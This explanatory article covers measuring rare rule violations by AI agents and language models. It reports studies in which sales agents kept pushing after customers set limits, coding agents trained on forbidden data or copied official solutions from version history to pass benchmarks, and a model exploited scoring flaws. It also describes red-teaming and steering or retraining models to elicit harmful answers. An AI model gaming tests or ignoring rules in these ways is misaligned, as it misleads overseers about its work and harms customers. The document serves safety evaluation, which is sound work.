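
The gap of 80 to 93 percentage points overstates how often the models broke a rule they could apply. A conversation counted as safe only if it also reached an acceptable ending, so a model that broke no rule but ran out of turns still failed. The share of conversations with at least one serious violation is a more direct measure, and it ranged from 67.8% to 92.8%. That measure depends on an automated judge whose accuracy Qin and Zhao did not check against human reviewers. They also chose situations where the rules forbade or restricted what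 the agent was under pressure to do, so these rates are far higher than we should expect in ordinary sales work.

The sales target explains only part of the problem. When Qin and Zhao told Qwen3-8B to assist the customer instead of making a sale, the share of conversations with a serious violation fell from 67.8% to 53.6%. The model also has to keep track of what the customer has said, choose the right tools and recognise when to stop. Instructing it to check its draft before sending it did not help, and 84.1% of conversations with that instruction contained a serious violation.

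Across all the models and prompts, Qin and Zhao classified 9,632 conversations as not safe. In 7,698 of them (about 80%), the agent kept pursuing its goal after the customer had set a limit. This suggests a systematic weakness, but they ran each conversation only once, so the study can't show how often the same conversation would fail again.

### Picking the best result can pick a violation

Even if violations are rare among a system's attempts, they may be common among the attempts that people keep. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The agents could train the program on one file of flights and check it against a second. The researchers then scored it on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the chance that the program ranked a late flight above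 a punctual one.

The study ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about how to use the data, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Five of the ten had trained on the second file as well as the first, and scored between 0.786 and 0.829. The other five had used information from the whole batch of flights to predict each flight, and scored between 0.712 and 0.804. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.770.

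A better hidden test might not have caught the violations. The agents that trained on both files had more data from the same year as the hidden flights, so their programs may really have predicted those flights better. The score measured how good the predictions were, not whether the agent had permission to use the data.

Selecting the best score favors these violations more as the number of attempts grows. If attempts are drawn at random from these 312 runs and the highest score is kept, the chance of keeping one of the seven top violations is about 2% with one attempt, 20% with ten and 68% with fifty. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided this by rejecting violations before choosing the best score, which requires a way to detect them.

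METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts at one set of tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would have put the model's score well above that of human experts.

Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way during training, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If breaking a rule raises the score and the reward doesn't account for the violation, training can make an occasional violation frequent.

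In the flight study, the violations were partly random before selection, since the same agent and model under the same settings usually obeyed the rules but sometimes broke them. The violations were also unevenly spread, as some combinations of agent and model never broke a rule in 52 runs, while one combination accounted for four of the five cases of training on the second file. Choosing programs by score then consistently favours violations, so the 3% rate among all runs can greatly understate the rate among the programs people use.

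## What does a test without violations prove?

A test without violations can rule out high violation rates, but it can't show that the rate is zero. The upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of trials, so a system that breaks no rule in 3,000 trials probably has a violation rate below 0.1%. This conclusion requires independent trials, test situations that resemble real use, a detector that misses no violations, and a system that doesn't change after the test.

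### The rule of three

If a system breaks a rule with probability p in each trial, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, a test of 100 trials will show no violations 37% of the time, so such a result is weak evidence against a 1% violation rate. A test of 500 trials will show none only 0.7% of the time.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result has exactly a 5% chance:

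(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This shortcut, the rule of three, goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of its examples, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) reuses, was a group of 167 patients who had no reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the reaction rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations on more than 30 patients without complications.

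| Trials without a violation | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 96 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The top row matters for AI agents because some operators let an agent act alone once a person has approved ten of its actions in a row. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. An email assistant trusted on this basis could still get about one in four deletions wrong.

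An upper bound is not an estimate of the rate. If one model commits no violations in 520 trials and another commits none in 2,100, the first has an upper bound about four times as high, but only because its test was shorter. *The Role of Informative Priors* warns that using such bounds in later calculations in order to be conservative may lead to worse decisions.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

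Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how well a test without violations distinguishes between two possible violation rates. (A red team is a group that tries to make a system misbehave.) She uses the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing no violations at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower rate. Multiplying the odds of the higher rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

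For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio for a clean result is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77.

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance after it. The result is weak evidence mainly because the test is short, not because the two rates are close. A system with a rate of 0.1% passes the test 59% of the time, so the ratio would be 0.59 even if the alternative were a system that never broke the rule.

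The table gives the ratios for other pairs of rates, again with 520 prompts. The further a ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

| Rates compared | Ratio after no violations | Ratio after one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result and a single violation are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that, the violation is stronger evidence, because we would expect a clean result at either rate. The clean result is stronger when the higher rate is above 0.13%, and Kaur calculates that at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one violation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

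But at 1%, one violation in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate. A model with a rate of 1% would commit about five violations on average, and a model with a rate of 0.5% would commit between two and three, so one violation fits the lower rate better. The higher rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for one violation to be evidence for it and for a clean result to be stronger evidence for the lower rate.

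These comparisons concern how often a model violates a rule. A single confirmed violation proves that the model is capable of violating it, but no number of trials without violations can prove that the model is incapable.

The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the two rates are equally likely before the test. Under Kaur's rule, the ratio must then be 0.01 or less. A test without violations reaches that ratio after 915 prompts if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only after 92,097 prompts if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

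### A sharper test can replace a longer one

Each trial without a violation multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the chance that the trial produces a violation if the model is unsafe, and q₀ is the chance if it is acceptable. For an ordinary prompt with q₁ = 0.1% and q₀ = 0.05%, this factor is 0.9995, so each such trial barely changes the odds.

Suppose a skilled red team that adapts its approach to each reply would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign by this team finds no violation, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a violation to provide the same evidence.

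The difference between a team's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models matters more than how high either rate is. If a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five campaigns without a violation would only reduce the combined ratio to 0.13. If it succeeded equally often against both, its failures would provide no evidence.

Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations. To measure q₁, a developer needs a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. A campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because the team chooses each prompt in response to earlier replies. The campaign also measures whether determined attackers can produce a violation, not how often ordinary users will encounter one.

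### When the assumptions fail

Trials are often not independent, because test builders tend to write many prompts from a few templates. Suppose 520 prompts come from 20 templates, and a model responds the same way to every version of a template. The test then contains only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the violation rate is 13.9% instead of 0.57%. In practice, responses to the same template are usually less correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, a beta-binomial model, one of the methods Kaur recommends for clustered prompts, gives an upper bound of about 1.2%.

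Sampling several answers to each prompt creates a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five answers to each. For four of the prompts, at least one answer was more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

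A test without violations also bounds the violation rate only for the mix of situations it covers. If an email assistant handles 3,000 ordinary messages without a violation, the upper bound of 0.1% applies only to ordinary messages. The rate may be far higher in an old archive or a much larger inbox.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but 0.057 to the real queries. The benchmarks were designed to resemble real attacks and may be closer to those, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could confirm this. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

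An imperfect detector also weakens the bound. If its recall is 50%, 520 trials with no detected violations give an upper bound of 1.15% on the violation rate, twice the bound with a perfect detector. If the recall is unknown, the test gives no bound.

### A clean record may not carry over to the next version

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, audited how often agents cheated on coding benchmarks. The audit, reported in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), covered only tasks that the agents had passed. It counted a violation when an agent had deliberately exploited the test, for instance by copying the official solution from the project's version history.

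On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 cheated on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed (73%), while Fable 5.1 cheated on 4 of the 36 it passed (11%). Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks, but that explains little of the drop, because Fable 5 cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

Violation rates can also rise from one model to a later one. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex cheated on 2 of 104 tasks, with a 95% interval that reached 6.7%. The later GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 71 of the same tasks, or 68%. Anyone who assumed that the earlier result still applied would have underestimated the rate at least tenfold, even using the top of the interval.

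Luo and colleagues did not hold constant whether the agents could reach the version history or the internet, so they can't say how much of these changes came from the models. But a developer who relies on an old test faces the same risk either way, because a new tool or network connection can change the violation rate even if the model stays the same.

GPT-6 Astra cheated on none of the 96 tasks it passed. The zero-failure bound for 96 trials is 3.1%, so a true rate of about 3% is still possible. Luo and colleagues report a slightly higher limit of 3.85% because they used the two-sided Wilson interval. The simplest textbook method, the Wald interval, would have given a range from 0% to 0%, wrongly ruling out any cheating. On another benchmark in the audit, Agents' Last Exam, the same model cheated on 1 of 24 tasks.

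The check on the audit's own detector has the same limitation. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 cases and agreed on 31 of them. The automated judges matched the agreed label in all 31, but their error rate could still be as high as 9.2%. It could be higher in the cases where the researchers disagreed, which were probably the difficult ones.

Repairing a fault also produces a new system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. To show that it hasn't, testers have to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. The miles Waymo drove without a violation before its August 2025 release, for example, could not have revealed the fault that the release introduced.

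### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical airliner systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years. To put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at that level, all the copies would have to run three times as long without a failure.

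Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use but can be tested on each one in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Faster computers have since made very large simulated tests practical for more systems. But two decades after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the detector reliable.

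In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had asked how long a system that has never failed will keep working. They showed that if an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To have a 95% chance, it would need to have run for 19,000 hours without failing.

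*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph. Estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. More common events take far fewer miles to test. For reported injuries, which occur at a human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the company would need about 3.9 million miles without one.

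That distance is now within reach. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. But that total would satisfy the calculation only if there were no deaths and one unchanging system drove all the miles, on roads comparable to those on which the human figure is based. Waymo changed its software at least twice in the second half of 2025.

### What earlier evidence can add

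In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) agreed with Kalra and Paddock about what miles driven can prove by themselves. But he thought it more realistic to ask how much those miles add to what people already have reason to believe about the car's safety, since nobody would develop an autonomous car without taking precautions first.

Evidence gathered before a test can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a system either never breaks a rule or breaks it in one of every 1,000 trials on average, and a developer wants to reduce the probability of the second possibility to 1%. If both possibilities are equally likely at first, this takes 4,593 trials without a violation. If a review of the design has already reduced the probability to 10%, it takes 2,397.

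A developer's record of safe products gives only limited confidence in the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and there is no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore justify 92% confidence, which is far too low for an airliner. The record also helps only if the new product resembles the old ones.

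The structure of a system can provide evidence too. If two programs fail independently, each once in 1,000 trials, they will fail together only once in a million, and testers can check the two individual rates with far fewer trials than the joint rate would need. But in experiments, separately written programs have tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the true rate of joint failure can be much higher. A mathematical proof can rule out some failures entirely, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world.

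*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use earlier evidence without assuming too much. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that the car already meets a certain standard. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that statement.

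With the prior beliefs assumed in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the method reduces the number of death-free miles needed from 275 million to 69 million. If deaths occur, the method's pessimism increases the distance needed. In an example with 43 deaths, it needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives to support the same claim.

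## How can a rate be estimated when almost no sample shows a violation?

Testers can estimate a very low violation rate by making violations more common and then correcting for the change, or by moving towards a violation in steps that are each fairly likely. They can also extrapolate from a model's internal calculations without finding any violations. In small models, researchers have checked such estimates down to rates of about one in a billion. For two commercial models, the lowest estimates were a few in 10,000. Most of these methods underestimate the rate if they miss one of the ways a system breaks the rule.

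### Importance sampling

Suppose a system violates a rule in one of every 10,000 samples. A test of 1,000 samples will show no violations about 90% of the time, and the zero-failure bound would then be 30 times the true rate. To estimate the rate to within about 10%, a tester needs to see roughly 100 violations, which takes about a million samples.

Importance sampling uses an altered system that breaks the rule more often. The tester samples from the altered system and gives each violation a weight, which corrects for how much more often the altered system produces it. Let P(x) be the probability that the original system produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered system does. Let h(x) be 1 if x breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The true violation rate, summed over all possible outputs, is

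Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is the average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over outputs from the altered system. A tester can therefore estimate the rate from n of those outputs:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Suppose the altered system breaks the rule in 10% of samples and produces every violating output 1,000 times as often as the original. Each violation then has a weight of 0.001. About 100 of 1,000 samples will be violations, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 9.5% of the rate. Sampling the original system directly would take about 1.1 million samples to be as precise.

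### When the altered system breaks the rule differently

Weights are rarely this equal. Suppose the email assistant deletes a contract without approval in 50 of every million samples and an invoice in another 50, so the total violation rate is again one in 10,000. The altered assistant deletes contracts in 10% of samples but invoices in one in a million. Each deleted contract then has a weight of 0.0005, and each deleted invoice a weight of 50.

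If many testers each take 1,000 samples, 999 in every 1,000 testers will see no deleted invoice. They will see about 100 deleted contracts, all with the same weight, and conclude that the rate is 50 per million, give or take 10%, which is half the true rate. The one remaining tester will see a deleted invoice and estimate a rate of about 5%, which is 500 times too high. Statisticians still call the estimate unbiased, because its average over all the testers is correct.

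Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the altered system's violation rate, then

(standard error / true rate)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

D measures how much the altered system's mix of violations differs from the original's, and is zero when the mixes are the same. With equal weights, only the first term remains. In the invoice example, D is about 25,000, and a tester using the altered assistant would need about 25 million samples for a 10% error, 25 times as many as with plain sampling.

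This is hard to detect from the samples, because the altered system hardly ever produces the violations that make D large. In a toy example, Yang and colleagues found that most batches of samples severely underestimated D.

Long outputs make it harder to keep the weights equal. The weight of a language model's answer is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original model is 5% less likely than the altered one to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and if it is 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000.

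A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the samples from the original system. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single deleted invoice can no longer raise the estimate 500-fold. The tester still has to wait for a deletion to appear in the samples.

### Learning where failures lie

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration of importance sampling on trained agents. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Another controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The researchers left the agents unchanged and altered the mix of starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose.

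Uesato and colleagues had to know which starting situations were dangerous. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, which was far too few falls to learn from. But earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often during training, so they trained a neural network on records from those versions to predict the chance of failure from each starting situation.

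The researchers sampled situations in proportion to their usual frequency multiplied by the square root of the predicted risk. The square root gives the smallest error when the same situation sometimes leads to a failure and sometimes doesn't. Only the relative sizes of the predicted risks mattered, because the mix of situations would be the same if the network overestimated every risk by the same factor.

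| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, with median reductions of 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The figures for estimating the rate are the numbers of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. These reductions were smaller, at 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, because a single dangerous start is enough to find a failure, but a good estimate requires samples of every common way of failing.

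The predictor also helped choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, even after 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor quickly identified the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable.

The method depends on the final agent's failures resembling the earlier ones. If later training removed the old weaknesses but introduced a new one, the predictor could miss it, and a short test would usually underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

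When failures cluster on a few inputs, a tester can find those inputs without a weaker agent. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each problem template by changing the names and numbers. They asked for several answers to each problem and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. A wrong answer is not a rule violation in the sense used so far, but the estimation problem is the same.

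In three combinations of model and template, a single value appeared in 81% to 86% of the failures. On a template about coloured balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

Kim and colleagues located such values with the cross-entropy method. They began with every value equally likely, ran the model, and made the values that appeared in failures more likely. After ten rounds, they used the resulting probabilities for importance sampling. On one template, they measured the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 156 times fewer samples than plain sampling needed for the same precision.

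Most of the other savings were far smaller, ranging from none to about 17-fold. Each figure is the best result over several settings, which a tester would have to choose in advance. The method saved little where failures were spread over many inputs. It worked better with more answers per problem, because majority voting removes random mistakes and leaves systematic ones. It may therefore save less on a model that answers only once.

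"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The failure rates that Kim and colleagues could measure precisely were higher than this. On one template, the three models failed between 0.025% and 0.061% of the time, at least 25 times the five-nines rate. The measurements were still precise enough to distinguish the models, which would all have scored above 99.9% on an ordinary benchmark.

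### Altering the model instead of the input

Angell and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by keeping each request fixed and altering the model. Their brute-force test of 313 harmful requests required 3.13 million answers per model. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Angell and colleagues made the altered models by activation steering. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations separately over a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely.

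Stronger steering yields more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's answers less, which makes the weights more uneven. To limit this, the researchers blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, which also ensured that any answer the original could give remained possible. They could also have the steered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest. They used a cross-entropy search on 10% of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

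With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. For harmful-answer rates around one in 10,000, even 500 samples were enough, although 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

This comparison can't confirm much lower rates. If a request produces ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95% interval already runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. Their estimate of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 therefore has no independent check. The true rate may be that low, or the steered model may have produced harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed more likely ones. In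 the second case, the large jump after a paraphrase is partly an artefact.

Yang and colleagues went further and retrained the model to break the rule. Steering needs examples of the violation, which are hard to collect when it is extremely rare. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, instead uses a signal that is available in every answer. If the violation is an unauthorised deletion, for instance, training could raise the probability of any delete command. Some of those commands would be authorised, and the tester would give them a weight of zero, which wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A signal that ignored some kinds of deletion would be more harmful, because the estimate could miss them.

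The researchers tested more than 300 events for which they had independent estimates of the true probability, some as rare as one in a billion. Some of these events were the appearance of chosen tokens in the output. When such an event was rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, 95% of the estimates made with 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million.

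### Moving towards a violation in steps

Multilevel splitting does not require altering the system, but it does require a score for how close each result came to a violation. For example, if a simulated car must always stay at least one metre from pedestrians, the score could be its smallest distance from any pedestrian.

1. The tester runs 1,000 random situations and keeps the 100 in which the car came closest.
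2. Small random changes to those 100 produce 900 new situations. The tester rejects any change that takes the car further away than the limit set by the 100, and makes changes towards unusual situations less likely to be accepted, so that the mix stays realistic.
3. The tester keeps the closest 100 of the resulting 1,000 and repeats the process.

Each level keeps 10% of the situations from the level before. If the sixth level ends at exactly one metre, the violation rate is

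0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The test takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the situations at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the rate, and plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match it. In practice, the new situations resemble the ones they came from, so the error is larger.

Errors can also compound across levels. If the true share at every level is 8% but is estimated at 10%, the final estimate will be almost four times too high. Splitting can't help if the score doesn't show whether a sample is getting closer to a violation. Uesato and colleagues had only a record of whether each agent failed, so they couldn't identify near-failures.

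Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to models they could access only by sending prompts and reading answers. They used their method, RareTrap, to estimate how often an answer would run to at least 20,000 tokens or consist almost entirely of repetition. Length and repetition increase gradually, so they work well as scores.

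Words can't be changed gradually, so the researchers represented each prompt by 200 random numbers, which they turned into 40 tokens using a small language model's vocabulary. They could then alter a prompt slightly by altering the numbers.

Eshra and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of these prompts, using 1,900 queries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated a rate of 0.034% using 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with that many queries would have found about one such answer. In four other comparisons, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy at much lower rates.

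The results apply only to these artificial prompts. When the researchers built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, the estimated rate of over-long answers from one Nvidia model fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. The method can compare models on the same strange prompts, but developers cannot use it to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

A tester can also choose which unfinished answers to continue. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), a model writes many answers at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method copies some of the answers that seem headed towards a violation and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps the same total probability. Early on, when the text gives few clues, the method uses the model's activations to help group the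 answers.

In splitting, the original model generates every word, so the samples remain useful if the definition of a violation changes. Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic stories by widening the definition of "toxic", which raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million. When they reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method, the estimate was 58% too low, because they had chosen the altered model to suit the narrower definition. Reused samples from splitting gave estimates within 15% of the true rate.

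The case for splitting is weaker with a fixed definition. In three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, splitting's estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, and at those rates plain sampling with the same 1,024 samples would have been about as accurate as splitting.

### Estimating without finding a violation

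Wu and Hilton wanted a method that would work even when nobody can find a violation. Their example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the chance that a random input gives that output is easy to estimate. If we treat the outputs as random, the chance is about one in 2²⁵⁶.

The researchers tested the methods by estimating how often a small language model would choose a given token when its inputs came from a known distribution. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find outputs with probabilities below one in 100,000. The researchers then compared the estimates with the rates from their runs of about 4.3 billion inputs.

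Two of the methods used importance sampling, which meant searching for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, extrapolated from activations. Just before these models choose a token, they reduce each input to a list of 512 numbers. The method splits each list into a component that pushes towards the target token and a remainder. It pairs the component from each input with the remainder from every other input, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would make the model choose the target.

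This estimate assumes that the component and the remainder are independent. It will be wrong if an extreme value of one makes an extreme value of the other more or less likely.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. But for the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true rates, which a tester who doesn't know those rates can't do.

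Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, evaluated the unadjusted estimates on the same problem. They also tried multilevel splitting inside the activations, which starts from typical activations and moves in steps towards ones that would make the model choose the target token. The method measures progress by the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor, and estimates the target's probability by multiplying the shares of activations that survive each level.

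This method mostly avoided estimates of zero and was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. But its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced the low estimates to the simplified formula they used to describe typical activations. The method can also reach activations that no real input would produce.

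Even the reference values are uncertain at these rates. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were random strings of tokens, and each event was a single output token. Whether the results extend to long answers from large models is still unknown.

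### Which method suits which test

| Method | Access needed | What is rare | Lowest rate estimated | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor from weaker agents | Training records and control of starting situations | The situation | About 1 in 110,000 | Too low if the final agent fails in new ways |
| Cross-entropy search of templates | Prompts and answers | The input | A few in 10,000 | Too low if the search misses some failures |
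| Steered model | Model weights | The answer to a fixed prompt | About 1 in 10,000 with a check | Too low if steering misses some violations |
| Retrained model | Model weights and training | The answer to a fixed prompt | 1 in a billion | Too low if training misses some violations |
| Splitting of unfinished answers | Activations | The answer to a fixed prompt | About 1 in 100,000 | None on average, but some runs return zero |
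| RareTrap | Prompts and answers | The input | A few in 10,000 | Not established |
| Search for inputs in small models | Model weights and input distribution | The input | 1 in a billion | Too low, often zero |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Activations | The input | 1 in a billion | Too high |
| Splitting inside activations | Activations | The input | 1 in a billion | Either way, sometimes far too low |

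An outside auditor of a commercial model usually can't see its weights or activations, so the auditor can use only methods that rely on prompts and answers. The methods that have estimated rates as low as one in a billion did so for simple events in small models. None of them has been independently checked on harmful answers from a large model at a rate of one in a million.

The methods for fixed prompts can also miss a rare trigger, even if they are precise on the prompts they test. A method that searches for rare inputs could find the trigger, but most of those in the table assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

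### Why low and high estimates deserve different penalties

Suppose a developer will release an email assistant only if its violation rate is below two per million, and expects it to handle a billion messages. If the true rate is ten per million and the estimate is ten times too low, the developer will release the assistant and should expect 10,000 violations. If the true rate is one per million and the estimate is ten times too high, the developer will delay an acceptable product. When a violation is serious, the underestimate is the worse mistake.

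Ordinary measures of error don't reflect this. The plain difference between the estimate and the truth is tiny for any rare event, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Comparing logarithms solves that problem but treats an estimate ten times too low the same as one ten times too high. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate p and an estimate q, the penalty is

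p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

| Estimate | Squared error in log₁₀ | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 4 | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 1 | 6.7 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 4 | 3.6 |

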